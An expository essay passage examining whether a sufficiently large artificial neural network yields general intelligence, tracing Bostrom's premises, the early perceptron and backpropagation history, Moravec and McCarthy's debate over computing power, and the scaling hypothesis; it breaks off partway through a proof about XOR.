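# Does intelligence follow from a good enough artificial neural network? The claim, its reductionist premise, and the forecasts built on it

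## What the claim says and the steps it takes

Brains produce intelligence largely with neurons, cells that pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. An artificial neural network is a computer program that loosely imitates this arrangement. It has many simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a function of the sum. The network learns when a training procedure changes the weights. The sufficiency claim, which some researchers have drawn from the resemblance to brains, is that a network with enough capacity and speed will become generally intelligent with little further design.

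If the claim is right, the substrate of thinking (brain tissue or a computer, for example) matters only for how much computing it can do. The arrival of human-level AI (a machine that can do about everything a human mind can do) then depends mostly on when the hardware will be ready. The philosopher Bostrom (1998) gave one of the fuller statements of this position in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. His version is useful because he marks where he is guessing.

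### An artificial neuron and how it learns

The model dates from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron. Alan Turing wrote in 1948 that machines of this sort "can behave in a very complicated manner when the number of units is large". Jurafsky and Martin (2024) open the neural networks chapter of their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, with Turing's line, but they add that modern language processing no longer draws on the biology of neurons.

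A unit takes some numbers x₁ to xₙ as inputs, multiplies each by its own weight, and adds a constant called the bias:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The unit's only other step is to pass z through a nonlinear function. The usual teaching example is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Jurafsky and Martin work through a unit with inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5. The sum is 0.5 + 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.87, and σ(0.87) is about 0.70.

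Suppose the right answer for those inputs was 1. With the standard measure of error for yes-or-no outputs, the slope of the error with respect to z is the output minus the target, here about 0.705 − 1 = −0.295. The training procedure multiplies this slope by each weight's input to find how much that weight affects the error, then moves the weight in the opposite direction. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.348, 0.477 and 0.930 and the bias becomes 0.795. The same inputs now give 0.79, which is closer to 1. The third weight hardly moves because its input was only 0.1, so it had little effect on the error. Training a network means repeating this over many examples.

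Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit with a simple threshold cannot compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Such a unit can only divide the possible inputs with a straight line, and no straight line separates the two input pairs where XOR is 1 from the two where it is 0. Three units in two layers can compute XOR if each unit outputs its sum when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. One hidden unit computes x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the output unit subtracts twice the second result from the first. Inputs of 0 and 1 give 1 − 0 = 1, and inputs of 1 and 1 give 2 − 2 = 0.

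A network still needs the right weights. According to the textbook chapter *Rosenblatt's Perceptron*, McCulloch and Pitts had shown that networks of simple neurons could in principle compute any logical function, but a person had to set the connections by hand for each task. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 added a rule for learning them from labelled examples. This rule could not train hidden units, because the examples don't give the correct outputs for those units. In 1986, Rumelhart et al. popularised a solution in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors*. Their method works backwards from the error at the output, using the chain rule to calculate how much each earlier weight contributed. They reported that hidden units trained this way come to represent important features of the task that nobody had specified.

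Whether a network could compute a function with the right weights is therefore a separate question from whether training will find those weights. Jurafsky and Martin blur this distinction when they remark that a network with one hidden layer "can be shown to learn any function". The mathematical results behind such remarks prove that suitable weights exist, given enough hidden units, but don't guarantee that training will find them.

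### Counting computation

An "op" is one elementary operation. A FLOP is an operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. The three-input unit above needs three multiplications and three additions, so six FLOP before the sigmoid. Speed is measured in operations per second. *GPU computational performance per dollar* (Our World in Data, 2025) counts floating-point operations per second at a precision of about seven decimal places. Older writing on AI tends to use MIPS, millions of instructions per second; personal computers passed 100 MIPS around 1997. These rates measure how fast a machine runs, while training compute is the total number of operations used to set the weights, however long that took.

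People use Moore's law to project such figures forward. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later of Intel, projected that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a page on the history of the integrated circuit. Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies capacity by 32 rather than by about 1,000. Bostrom proposed restating the law as exponential growth in the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, since that is what matters to an AI laboratory.

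Performance per dollar is still growing, but unevenly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, which means it doubled every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then rose steeply as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

### The argument in five premises

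Written out in full, the route from neurons to a date runs as follows.

1. The activity of neurons produces human intelligence.
2. What matters in that activity is the computation it performs.
3. Artificial units can carry out that computation.
4. Given enough units and enough speed, the right organisation is cheap to obtain, because simple learning rules find it. So adequate hardware yields intelligence.
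5. Hardware growth is predictable. So the date is predictable.

Premise 1 is the least contested among scientists. Shores (2009), summarising a plan by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg for copying brains into computers, lists physicalism first among the plan's philosophical assumptions. This is the view that physics can explain the basis of everything, including minds. Premise 1 goes slightly further, since a physicalist could still think that hormones or the rest of the body help produce the mind. Bostrom answers the chemical version of this objection by arguing that the balance of neurotransmitters is crucial to a working brain but carries very little information compared with the pattern of synapses.

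That answer depends on premise 2. A living neuron does many things, most of them to stay alive, but under this premise only its contribution to the network's signal processing needs to be copied. Bostrom conceded that nobody knew how much detail a simulation would have to keep, but he thought it "a good bet" that simple standardised elements could replace neurons. For premise 3, he set aside as implausible the proposal by Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose that the brain exploits quantum states inside its cells, and assumed in the rest of the paper that it is false.

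Most of the serious disagreement concerns premise 4. Bostrom's case for it rests on the flexibility of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one area of cortex can take on another's function, then a general learning process probably organises most of the cortex, and the genes need not specify each circuit. He guessed that the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. He also said the idea would fail if the brain relied on a colossal amount of inborn wiring, with a separate and hopelessly complicated design for each ability.

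The ferret experiments are decent evidence that cortex is versatile, but weaker evidence that the learning rule is simple or easy to discover. In 1998 Bostrom judged that backpropagation, the procedure Rumelhart and his colleagues had described, worked for networks of a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Developers have since used it to train networks with many billions of weights, which shows he was wrong about the method but helps his premise.

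Premise 5 turns the other premises into a predicted date. If human-level AI needs N operations per second, the best machines now manage C, and capacity doubles every T years, the wait is T × log₂(N/C). Because of the logarithm, even large mistakes about N change the wait only modestly. An estimate of N that is ten times too low adds only 3.3 doublings, or three to five years at the doubling times of 12 to 18 months that Bostrom considered. So a forecaster could be very unsure how much computing a brain does and still feel fairly sure of the decade in which human-level AI would arrive.

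But the formula has no term for the time it takes to find a method that works. It also treats N as fixed, whereas Our World in Data notes that better software often brings substantial speedups on the same hardware, so the hardware needed for a given result can fall. The growth rate is also partly a matter of choice. The Computer History Museum describes Moore's prediction as a self-fulfilling prophecy that the chip industry adopted as a driving principle. Bostrom himself would not rely on Moore's law for more than about fifteen years ahead.

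### Three meanings of "emerges directly"

People who hold the sufficiency claim sometimes say that intelligence will emerge directly from a large enough network. This statement can mean at least three things.

The claim can mean that hardware alone is enough, so that assembling the processors produces a mind. Almost nobody believes this. Bostrom says explicitly that superintelligence takes software as well as hardware, and he offers the biological counterexample that whales and dolphins can have much bigger cortices than humans yet lack language and abstract thought on our level. A common objection to the sufficiency claim is that computers are already extremely fast and speed has not made them think. This objection works against the hardware-only reading but not the others.

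On a more moderate reading, hardware plus a general learning rule is enough. The designer supplies the rule and the network's size, and training with that rule produces the organisation. This is premise 4, which doesn't specify what the network learns from.

The most careful reading adds rich experience to the hardware and the learning rule. Bostrom's version requires powerful hardware, suitable learning rules, a steady flow of sensory input and an adequate initial architecture, which is the layout a network has before it learns anything. He thought the sensory input would be easy to arrange with cameras, microphones and perhaps robot limbs. He considered the architecture a more serious problem that might take a considerable amount of hand-coding, which fits poorly with the phrase "little further design". The more starting structure a person puts in by hand, the less the claim is one of sufficiency,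 and its supporters don't all agree on how much is too much.

The two moderate readings lead to different forecasts. If a learning rule and hardware are enough, a bigger network should keep improving on whatever data it has. If experience is also needed, a huge network with poor data will stall, and a forecast based only on hardware trends will give the wrong date.

### Reductionism and the constructive claim

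Reductionism here is the thesis that intelligence is nothing more than the activity of its parts, the neurons, and can be explained by them. The constructive claim is the stronger thesis that someone who knows the parts and their laws can work out how to build the whole, or when to expect it. The physicist Philip Anderson denied that the constructive claim follows from reductionism.

The XOR network shows the gap on a small scale. No single threshold unit can compute XOR, but the three-unit network can, and anyone can check each sum by hand. Reductionism is plainly true of this network. Yet the formula for a unit alone doesn't specify which three units to connect or what weights to give them. An engineer can find these by trial and error in a network this small, but not in one with billions of weights.

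XOR is also a very modest case of emergence, in which a whole has properties that its parts lack and that are hard to predict from the parts, though prediction is hardly difficult with three units. Emergence in this sense is compatible with reductionism, since a property that is hard to predict can still be fully explained in terms of the parts once somebody has found it. But if the properties of a large network are hard to predict from its units, then knowing the units is a poor guide to how many of them intelligence requires, which is a problem for the constructive claim.

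Supporters of the sufficiency claim can avoid part of this difficulty. They say they don't need to know how a mind is organised, because a learning rule will find that organisation for them. They still need a reason to expect the learning rule to succeed, and reductionism doesn't provide one. A person can accept premises 1 to 3 entirely and still consider premise 4 uncertain.

### Competence, not consciousness

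Intelligence in this argument means competence, or what a system can do. I. J. Good likewise defined an "ultraintelligent machine" only by its ability to far surpass the intellectual activities of any human, a definition Chalmers quotes at the start of *The Singularity*. Whether such a machine would have experiences is a separate question, which Bostrom explicitly leaves open in his definition of superintelligence. The philosopher John Searle's attack on "strong AI" is about whether running a program could ever amount to having a mind, so even if it is correct, it does not show that a machine will fail at any task. Consciousness becomes relevant only if an author argues that some competence depends on it.

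### Where the rival views part company

Researchers who think that the principles of intelligence must be discovered first usually accept that neurons compute and that machines could do the same computing, but they deny premise 4. They think the hard part is finding the right organisation, and that no amount of hardware will enable a simple learning rule to do it.

People who say that a mind needs a body or a culture hold either a milder or a stronger view. Those with the milder view also dispute premise 4, and they differ from Bostrom mainly over how much experience is enough and whether cameras and microphones can supply it. Those with the stronger view reject premise 1, because they locate intelligence in a whole organism dealing with its surroundings and treat the neurons as one component. People who think that only living cells can produce intelligence deny premise 2 if they think the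 chemistry itself matters, or premise 3 if they think the cells perform some computation that artificial units can't. The quantum proposal belongs with these last two objections.

Whole brain emulation, the plan to scan a particular brain and run a copy of it on a computer, is more an indirect route to the same goal than a rival to the claim. Its supporters need premises 1 to 3 in a demanding form, but they don't need premise 4, because they would copy the organisation from a brain that already has it. Someone can also accept that an adequate network will become intelligent and still decline to predict the year, because nobody has established how much computing an adequate network needs.

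## The view that an adequate network will become intelligent

Premise 4, the claim that a simple learning rule will find the right organisation once the hardware is big enough, had supporters before anyone had built a machine to test it. Its supporters disagree about how much the network can do by itself and how much its builder must understand first, but very few have said that size alone is enough.

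### Random wiring and a teacher

In a 1948 report, Turing described "unorganised machines", networks of simple units connected largely at random and then trained. In the simplest type, every unit receives two signals, each 0 or 1, and sends out 0 only if both are 1. Units like this are enough to build any logic circuit. In another type, each connection has a switch, and the trainer organises the network by setting the switches, a process Turing called "appropriate interference, mimicking education". He claimed that with enough units, a trainer could get such a machine to do anything an ordinary computer program can do.

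Turing also suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an unorganised machine, according to Compucology's *Unorganized machines and the brain*. If he was right, education supplies most of the brain's organisation, and the builder of a machine doesn't have to know that organisation in advance. But Turing gave no general rule for choosing the switch settings, so the trainer of a large network would have had little guidance.

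The perceptron's learning rule filled this gap. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, assumed that the brain's most important networks are largely random at birth, with minimal genetic constraints. His machine had a "retina" of sensory points that were either on or off. Each of its association units received signals from a random scatter of these points. Some connections excited the unit and others inhibited it, and the unit fired if the excitation minus the inhibition reached a threshold. The association units fed competing response units. As soon as one response got ahead, it shut down the association units feeding its rivals.

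Each association unit also had a "value", the strength of the signal it sent on. The first time the experimenter showed the machine a picture, chance determined which response won. If the experimenter reinforced that response, the association units that had just been active gained value, making the same response to that picture more likely next time. In the simplest version of the rule these gains were permanent, so a response reinforced more often than another built up a larger total and gained an advantage that had nothing to do with the picture. Another version kept each response's total constant by taking value from its inactive units. If four of a response's ten units were active, each of the four gained 1 and each of the other six lost 2/3.

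Rosenblatt simulated the perceptron on an IBM 704 computer in 1957, then built it as a machine, the Mark I. According to *Mark I Perceptron*, a page on the machine's history, it had 400 photocells in a 20-by-20 grid and no stored program. It stored what it learned in the settings of 512 variable resistors, which were turned by motors. *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (Murray, 1961), from Rosenblatt's laboratory, reported that the Mark I could be taught to recognise simple graphic forms and tended strongly to generalise.

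In an article for *Research Trends*, Rosenblatt wrote that after seeing a limited sample of a class of forms, the system could recognise any member of the class. He was more careful in the 1958 paper, where he derived the probability of a correct response and showed that it settles above chance when the pictures fall into classes whose members resemble each other. Adding association units can bring that level arbitrarily close to certainty, and under certain conditions pictures the machine has never seen approach the same level. This is an early mathematical version of the idea that a bigger network is enough, although it applies only to sorting stimuli into classes. Rosenblatt also showed that the machine has no basis for generalising from random pictures with nothing in common, so success depended on what the network learned from as well as on its size.

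Rosenblatt asked whether the perceptron could manage speech and thinking without any change in principle, and answered that it seemed to reach its limit at relationships. It could learn to name an object's colour if the object was on the left and its shape if it was on the right. But a request such as "name the object left of the square" was generally too difficult, and he thought this would take a system "more advanced in principle than the perceptron". Minsky and Papert later proved exactly where some of the limits lay.

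Newspapers were less restrained. In July 1958, the New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" (Smithsonian magazine, *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison Was a Woman*). In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) compared the reporters to a pack of happy bloodhounds and quoted an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. He insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model" and that inventing devices for artificial intelligence was not his main concern. The same book has a section on "back-propagating" error corrections to earlier connections, 24 years before the paper by Rumelhart and his colleagues. Rosenblatt's units switched fully on or off, so he had no slope from which to calculate the corrections and had to make some of them at random.

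### Good's network and its teacher

Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, went further than Rosenblatt in predicting what a network might eventually do. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". A machine that uses language has to deal with meaning, but Good thought its designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning before they start, because "the artificial neural network will largely take care of it".

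He added that the designers would have to choose the network's parameters correctly and connect it adequately to its senses and means of acting. The machine could then learn from reward and punishment, and teaching it would resemble teaching a child. Some knowledge of semantics would help the teacher, but not necessarily more than it helps a child's teacher.

Good expected the network to learn its own content, but only within a design that people had got right. He expected to find the right parameters, and even the right design philosophy, by successive approximation, with much speculation early on. He also wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires understanding more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Much of his monograph develops a theory, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, of how the brain stores memories and meanings in groups of neurons.

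Good wanted a network because of his hardware estimates. He put the human cortex at about five billion neurons and expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times faster than the brain. On those figures, a machine that handled one neuron per pulse would still be about 5,000 times too slow, even without counting the thousands of synapses on each neuron. He concluded that the machine would probably need a huge number of parts working at once, and suggested giving them tiny radio transmitters and receivers, with the accuracy of the tuning representing the strength of each connection. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he thought a hundred billion dollars might pay for all the neurons of a brain and of a whole person. But he allowed that a machine made of reliable components might need fewer operations than the brain, whose neurons sometimes fail.

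### Power first

Hans Moravec worked on computer vision at Stanford in the 1970s and became convinced that his field had far too little computing power. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) compared AI to the history of flight and wrote, "With enough power anything will fly." Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but early attempts such as Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft struggled because they had too little power for their weight. Engineers learned the finer points of aerodynamics most easily after they had some experience with bad aeroplanes.

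Moravec thought AI was in Langley's position. He estimated that the computers of the time were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system. He claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but couldn't run them, so they were looking for methods that needed less computation and might not exist. With faster machines they could try out competing schemes, see which worked and improve them.

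This argument is about computing power in general and doesn't depend on neural networks. Moravec went on to discuss how people might write Lisp and Algol programs for many processors working together. He argued that researchers should get the power first and the understanding later. That supports the first half of premise 4, that hardware matters a great deal, but gives little reason to think that a learning rule would then be enough to produce intelligence. John McCarthy, who ran the laboratory where Moravec worked, did not accept that speed was the main obstacle.

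In the analogy with flight, power can lift a roof shingle because any flat surface that meets the air at an angle produces some lift. Speed will help a crude AI program in the same way only if the program already does a little of what intelligence requires. Chess programs did, and in the revised essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec described one that won the Minnesota Open in 1977 on a computer about 20 times faster than those earlier programs had used. But he found seeing, hearing and common sense the most disappointing areas, and it was much less clear that anyone had a common-sense program that only needed to run faster.

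Moravec later used the point to explain why AI had stagnated. In a 1997 passage that Bostrom quotes, he says that the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS for several decades because budgets fell as fast as the price of computing. Researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s and $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s, and in the 1990s many worked on personal computers that cost a few thousand dollars. Then the power of these machines rose to 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 in 1997, and computers started to read text, recognise speech and drive robots across the country.

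Bostrom uses this history to answer people who think AI will fail because it has failed before. It works reasonably well as an answer, since a field that never had adequate machines hasn't been fairly tested. It is weaker as evidence that hardware is enough. Methods also changed over the same years (backpropagation is one example), so the revival could have come from better methods, faster machines or both. Running the old programs on the new machines would help separate the two. Even if 1 MIPS was too little for the methods researchers tried, we still don't know how much would have been enough.

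Bostrom adds that the computers of the seventies had roughly the computing power of insects and achieved roughly insect-level intelligence. This comparison is too simple, since Moravec himself listed a program from that decade that did algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people with experience in those fields. He thought machines lagged most in the functions for which humans are "specially wired". That fits the hardware explanation, because those functions may take the most computing. But it also suggests that evolution put useful structure into the wiring, and a builder might have to supply something similar.

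### What evolution had to add

Supporters of the sufficiency claim think intelligence evolved too often and too quickly to need an intricate design. Moravec pointed out that octopuses and squid developed large brains and imaging eyes independently of vertebrates. He described a film in which an octopus repeatedly probes a corked fishbowl containing a lobster, returns to its lair several times, and finally pulls the cork. Some birds learn as well as the more capable mammals do, but with brain regions that mammals lack. He took these cases as a sign that intelligence is easier to construct than people sometimes assume.

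The revised essay gives a more general reason. The number of possible designs rises exponentially with the number of components, so a blind search for a complicated device would take far too long. Evolution gets around this by building in stages, from molecules to cells to organs, and engineers can do the same. Moravec concluded that if nature has produced something, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. That seems right, although it could still take longer than anyone expects.

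Bostrom's version concerns the last step, from apes to humans. The brain changes that set *Homo sapiens* apart happened over a relatively brief period, which Bostrom thinks was too short for much specific content to evolve in the new parts of the cortex. If so, humans must learn most of what they know and can do, and the genetic difference between ape and human brains may amount to simple changes in a few basic parameters.

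Whales are an obvious difficulty for the claim, because they have enormous brains but don't do science. Its supporters disagree about how intelligent whales and dolphins are. Good cited an estimate that one whale has about three times as many neurons as a human and remarked, perhaps half seriously, that some whales might be ultraintelligent. Moravec wrote that some dolphins are as good as people at many kinds of problem solving. Bostrom denied that dolphins have abstract language, and cited an experiment in which a dolphin learned to work a mechanism that released fish on both sides of a divided pool. The experimenters then moved it to the other side and put a second dolphin next to the mechanism. The second dolphin took as long as the first to work out what to do, so apparently the first had not told it, though one task is fairly weak evidence that dolphins lack abstract language.

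Bostrom's reply to the objection was that something very simple could account for the difference. Perhaps, he suggested, the human cortex has an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships and the whale's doesn't. He thought it more likely that humans have some structural feature that other animals lack, but that this too could result from adjusting a few parameters. On his account, human thought requires a large cortex and a small addition to it.

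Bostrom may be right, but a small addition may still be hard to find. Forty yes-or-no choices fit on one line of paper, but they have about a trillion possible combinations. Evolution could test its variations on whole populations of animals over a very long time. Engineers may make up for this because they search more cleverly than mutation does and can discard a bad design in a day. Still, Bostrom could not say in 1998 which parameters matter, so although his reply gave builders reason for hope, they could not use it as a guide.

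### Too few genes to list the synapses

A second argument for learning over inborn design, stated in Compucology, is that DNA can't store enough information to specify the position and connections of every neuron. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs. Each can be one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to store, so the genome can hold about 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. Bostrom's figures of 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each give 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Identifying one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹) bits, or about 36.5. A full wiring list would therefore need about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, nearly three million times what the genome can hold.

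So the genes can't contain a list of the brain's connections. Supporters infer that learning must supply most of the organisation. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador accepted a similar calculation in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), but argued that the genome's small capacity forces evolution to find short rules for wiring the brain. "Connect each cell to its four nearest neighbours", for example, fixes the wiring of a sheet of cells of any size. Zador argued that such rules give animals a great deal of structure before they learn anything. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders hatch ready to hunt, which is too soon for them to have learned these skills from scratch.

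Zador's objection is a good one, because the calculation rules out a detailed blueprint but doesn't show that a newborn brain is anywhere near random. Rosenblatt's assumption of largely random wiring goes well beyond what the calculation shows. Supporters still have an upper limit on the size of the starting design. The genome also has to build the rest of the body, so the rules that wire the brain must fit in well under 800 megabytes, which makes the design at most a moderately large piece of software and possibly a very small one. As with the whales, nobody can tell from its length how hard it will be to discover.

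### One cortex for many jobs

Bostrom's main evidence that the design is simple was the flexibility of the cortex, as seen in the rewired ferrets and blind Braille readers of the previous section. He also noted that young brains can often compensate for sizeable damage to the cortex by using other areas. He cites 1991 work in which Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary found that visual cortex could take over functions that normally belong to the area for touch. Under the microscope, the cortex also looks remarkably similar across regions and even across species, particularly in infants. Bostrom took this uniformity as a further sign that inborn differences between regions matter little.

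Bostrom admitted that the argument has limits. People who lose the hippocampus, an older part of the brain, can no longer learn new facts or remember new events, and no other region takes over its function. He left open whether some small patches of cortex might also be irreplaceable.

Tamar Makin and John Krakauer challenged the central examples in *Against Cortical Reorganisation* (2023). They re-examined well-known cases, including the ferrets and the blind readers, and argued that none shows a brain area acquiring a function it could not perform before. They think the areas already had the relevant connections and abilities, and that injury, blindness or training strengthened or revealed them. On this reading, a blind person's visual cortex already received some information from other senses, and that information has more influence when the eyes send nothing.

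This weakens Bostrom's picture of a general-purpose cortex that specialises mainly through experience. It may be less of a problem for the idea that most of the cortex works in the same way. If a ferret's auditory cortex can process visual signals with machinery it already had, then that machinery was never purely for hearing. Makin and Krakauer deny that a region can become something new, but the regions could still have a lot in common to begin with. What they share would then include inborn structure as well as a learning rule, and someone building an artificial version would need to know what that structure is.

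### How much neuroscience the builder needs

In 1998 Bostrom thought that builders would get the learning rules and the starting structure from studying brains. He contrasted this bottom-up approach with CYC, a project whose staff had spent more than a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb by hand. He did not think the existing learning methods were good enough. Backpropagation needs the right answer for every output, and he couldn't see where those answers would come from outside a few specialised tasks. He preferred Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together and doesn't need the right answers. But he noted that nobody had shown how it could produce everything a brain learns. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists might know enough in about fifteen years. In a later postscript he said he had outlined one side of the case, and that someone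 could also outline a case against.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds a similar position, although critics often say he thinks speed alone will produce intelligence. Engadget's *We don't understand AI because we don't understand intelligence* says that he and others suggest ever-increasing power "will automatically lead to human intelligence", and then quotes him denying it. Kurzweil said in 2006 that powerful enough hardware would not by itself give human-level intelligence, and that people would also have to reverse-engineer the brain to learn how it performs its functions. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he likewise complained that Lanier had ignored his main thesis, which was about the software of intelligence.

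Kurzweil shares the optimism of premise 5. He believes that brain research is advancing exponentially, as computing is, and so expects researchers to discover the missing principles on a predictable schedule. This further assumption is less secure than the one about computing, because a doubling in the number of transistors is easy to measure, while researchers can double the detail of their brain scans and still not know which details matter.

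### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

More recent supporters of the claim mostly no longer rely on advances in neuroscience. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward), concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in what people know about the task. This helped for a while, but progress levelled off, and the approach was eventually overtaken by methods that relied on search or learning and could use far more computation. Sutton considered the lesson bitter because researchers like to see their own understanding in the machine. He advised them to build in general methods for finding and capturing knowledge rather than the knowledge itself.

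Sutton's argument doesn't depend on any claim about brains, so the doubts about cortex and genes don't affect it. But it compares methods with each other, and a method can beat all its rivals at Go and still fall short of general intelligence. The winning methods also contained much human design. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that networks for vision succeeded partly because people had built in the fact that an object stays the same wherever it appears in the picture.

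The scaling hypothesis turns Sutton's comparison into a prediction. The essayist Gwern Branwen set out a strong and a weak form of it in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The strong form, unlike the weak form, amounts to the sufficiency claim. According to it, once people find one suitable architecture, they can train ever larger networks of that kind, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its data. In the weak form, a general intelligence would be very large, but people still have to discover its separate parts.

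Supporters' reasoning is easiest to see in a network that learns to predict the next word of a text. The text itself contains the right answer, which resolves Bostrom's worry about where the answers would come from. If some of the texts contain sums, the network can lower its error by memorising a few common ones. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a procedure for addition takes up much less of the network than a list of all the results. With enough varied examples, learning to add becomes the more efficient solution. Supporters expect the same to happen with grammar, then with facts about the world, and eventually with reasoning, because a network can make the last improvements in prediction only if it follows what the text is about.

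The doubtful step is the inference that training will find a compact procedure because it needs fewer resources. Weights that implement such a procedure may exist without training ever reaching them. Training could instead produce a patchwork of shortcuts that works on common cases and fails on unusual ones. The hypothesis does not rule this out, so only experiments on large networks can show how often it happens.

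### Where its supporters stand now

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, still holds something close to the strong form. He told Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview that he had kept the view he wrote down in 2017 under the name "the big blob of compute hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, clever techniques matter little compared with a few ingredients, such as the amount of computation, the quantity and quality of the data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working as the network grows. These ingredients include more than hardware, and getting good data may take a lot of human work.

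Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years one of the best-known advocates of large networks, has moved further. In a speech at the University of Toronto in June 2025, he repeated the basic argument that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer should be able to do the same things. But that November he told Patel that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform what the models could do, and said that they generalise much worse than people. He seems to have kept premises 1 to 3 and given up part of premise 4.

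Sutton surprised some of his readers too, when he told Patel in September 2025 that large language models are not a clear example of his lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they get their knowledge from text people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience, by acting and seeing what happens, to overtake them eventually. He therefore agrees with those who think a network needs the right kind of experience as well as size, a view similar to Good's condition that the machine must have adequate senses and a way to act.

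## The view that principles of intelligence must be discovered first

Many researchers who reject premise 4 think that a faster computer only runs a method faster, and that nobody has the right method yet. If they are correct, human-level AI depends on discoveries about how reasoning, seeing and learning work, and we can't use chip prices to predict when people will make those discoveries.

### McCarthy's doubts about raw power

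John McCarthy, the head of Moravec's laboratory, made an argument of this kind in reply to Moravec's 1976 essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that the AI ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, with a billion times the processing power. That is a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. He also thought the computers of 1976 could achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough.

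Moravec had claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. McCarthy called this "simply false." He argued that a slow computer can run any program a fast one can, given enough memory and time. He calculated from Moravec's estimates that a computer should need only 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, to completely process a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points. A newer model, the KL-10, should need 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. If he had a brute-force method for vision, he could have run it overnight and shown people the result.

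This is a good argument against anyone who claims to already have the method, but speed also helps people find methods. Programmers run a program, see where it fails and change it. A thousand nine-hour runs would take about a year. McCarthy partly conceded the point when he wrote that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase in power.

McCarthy also considered it a fallacy to argue for neural networks on the grounds that animals have them. Evolution can't reach every possible design, so engineers may be able to use designs that it can't. (He acknowledged that he might have misread Moravec, who was perhaps only comparing nerves with hormones.) His argument is a fair objection to the idea that AI must use networks, but a weaker one to the sufficiency claim, which is only that a network would work.

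McCarthy's imaginary machine now more or less exists. A single AI chip can perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, roughly a billion times the 1 MIPS that AI researchers had in the 1970s. But developers use these chips to run methods developed after 1976, so we can't infer from their success what the older ideas could have done with the same computing power.

Moravec returned to the subject in an essay after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Some AI researchers still thought existing hardware was sufficient and only conceptual problems remained. He found this plausible for reasoning but absurd for perception. Reasoning involves only a few symbols at a time, whereas eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. Programs that interpret even snippets of such data must weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses.

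In the same essay, Moravec described a trade-off between computing power and insight. Copying a brain neuron by neuron takes an enormous amount of computing, but doesn't require understanding what large groups of neurons do together. A more abstract program would need less computing but be harder to find. He thought a very abstract program for humanlike intelligence might run on existing computers, though devising it could take geniuses their whole lives or be beyond human ability. So he and McCarthy agreed that insight can replace hardware to some extent, but disagreed about which would be easier to get. Moravec expected robot makers to succeed through gradual improvement, using trial and error wherever their insight failed.

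### What one layer of weights cannot do

McCarthy did not try to prove that more power would fail. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, had already proved that it would for certain tasks and certain networks. XOR is the simplest case. Suppose a unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ. To compute XOR, it has to meet four conditions:

- With inputs 0 and 0 it must stay off, so 0 ≤ θ.
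- With inputs 1 and 0 it must fire, so w₁ > θ.
- With inputs 0 and 1 it must fire, so w₂ > θ.
- With inputs 1 and 1 it must stay off, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

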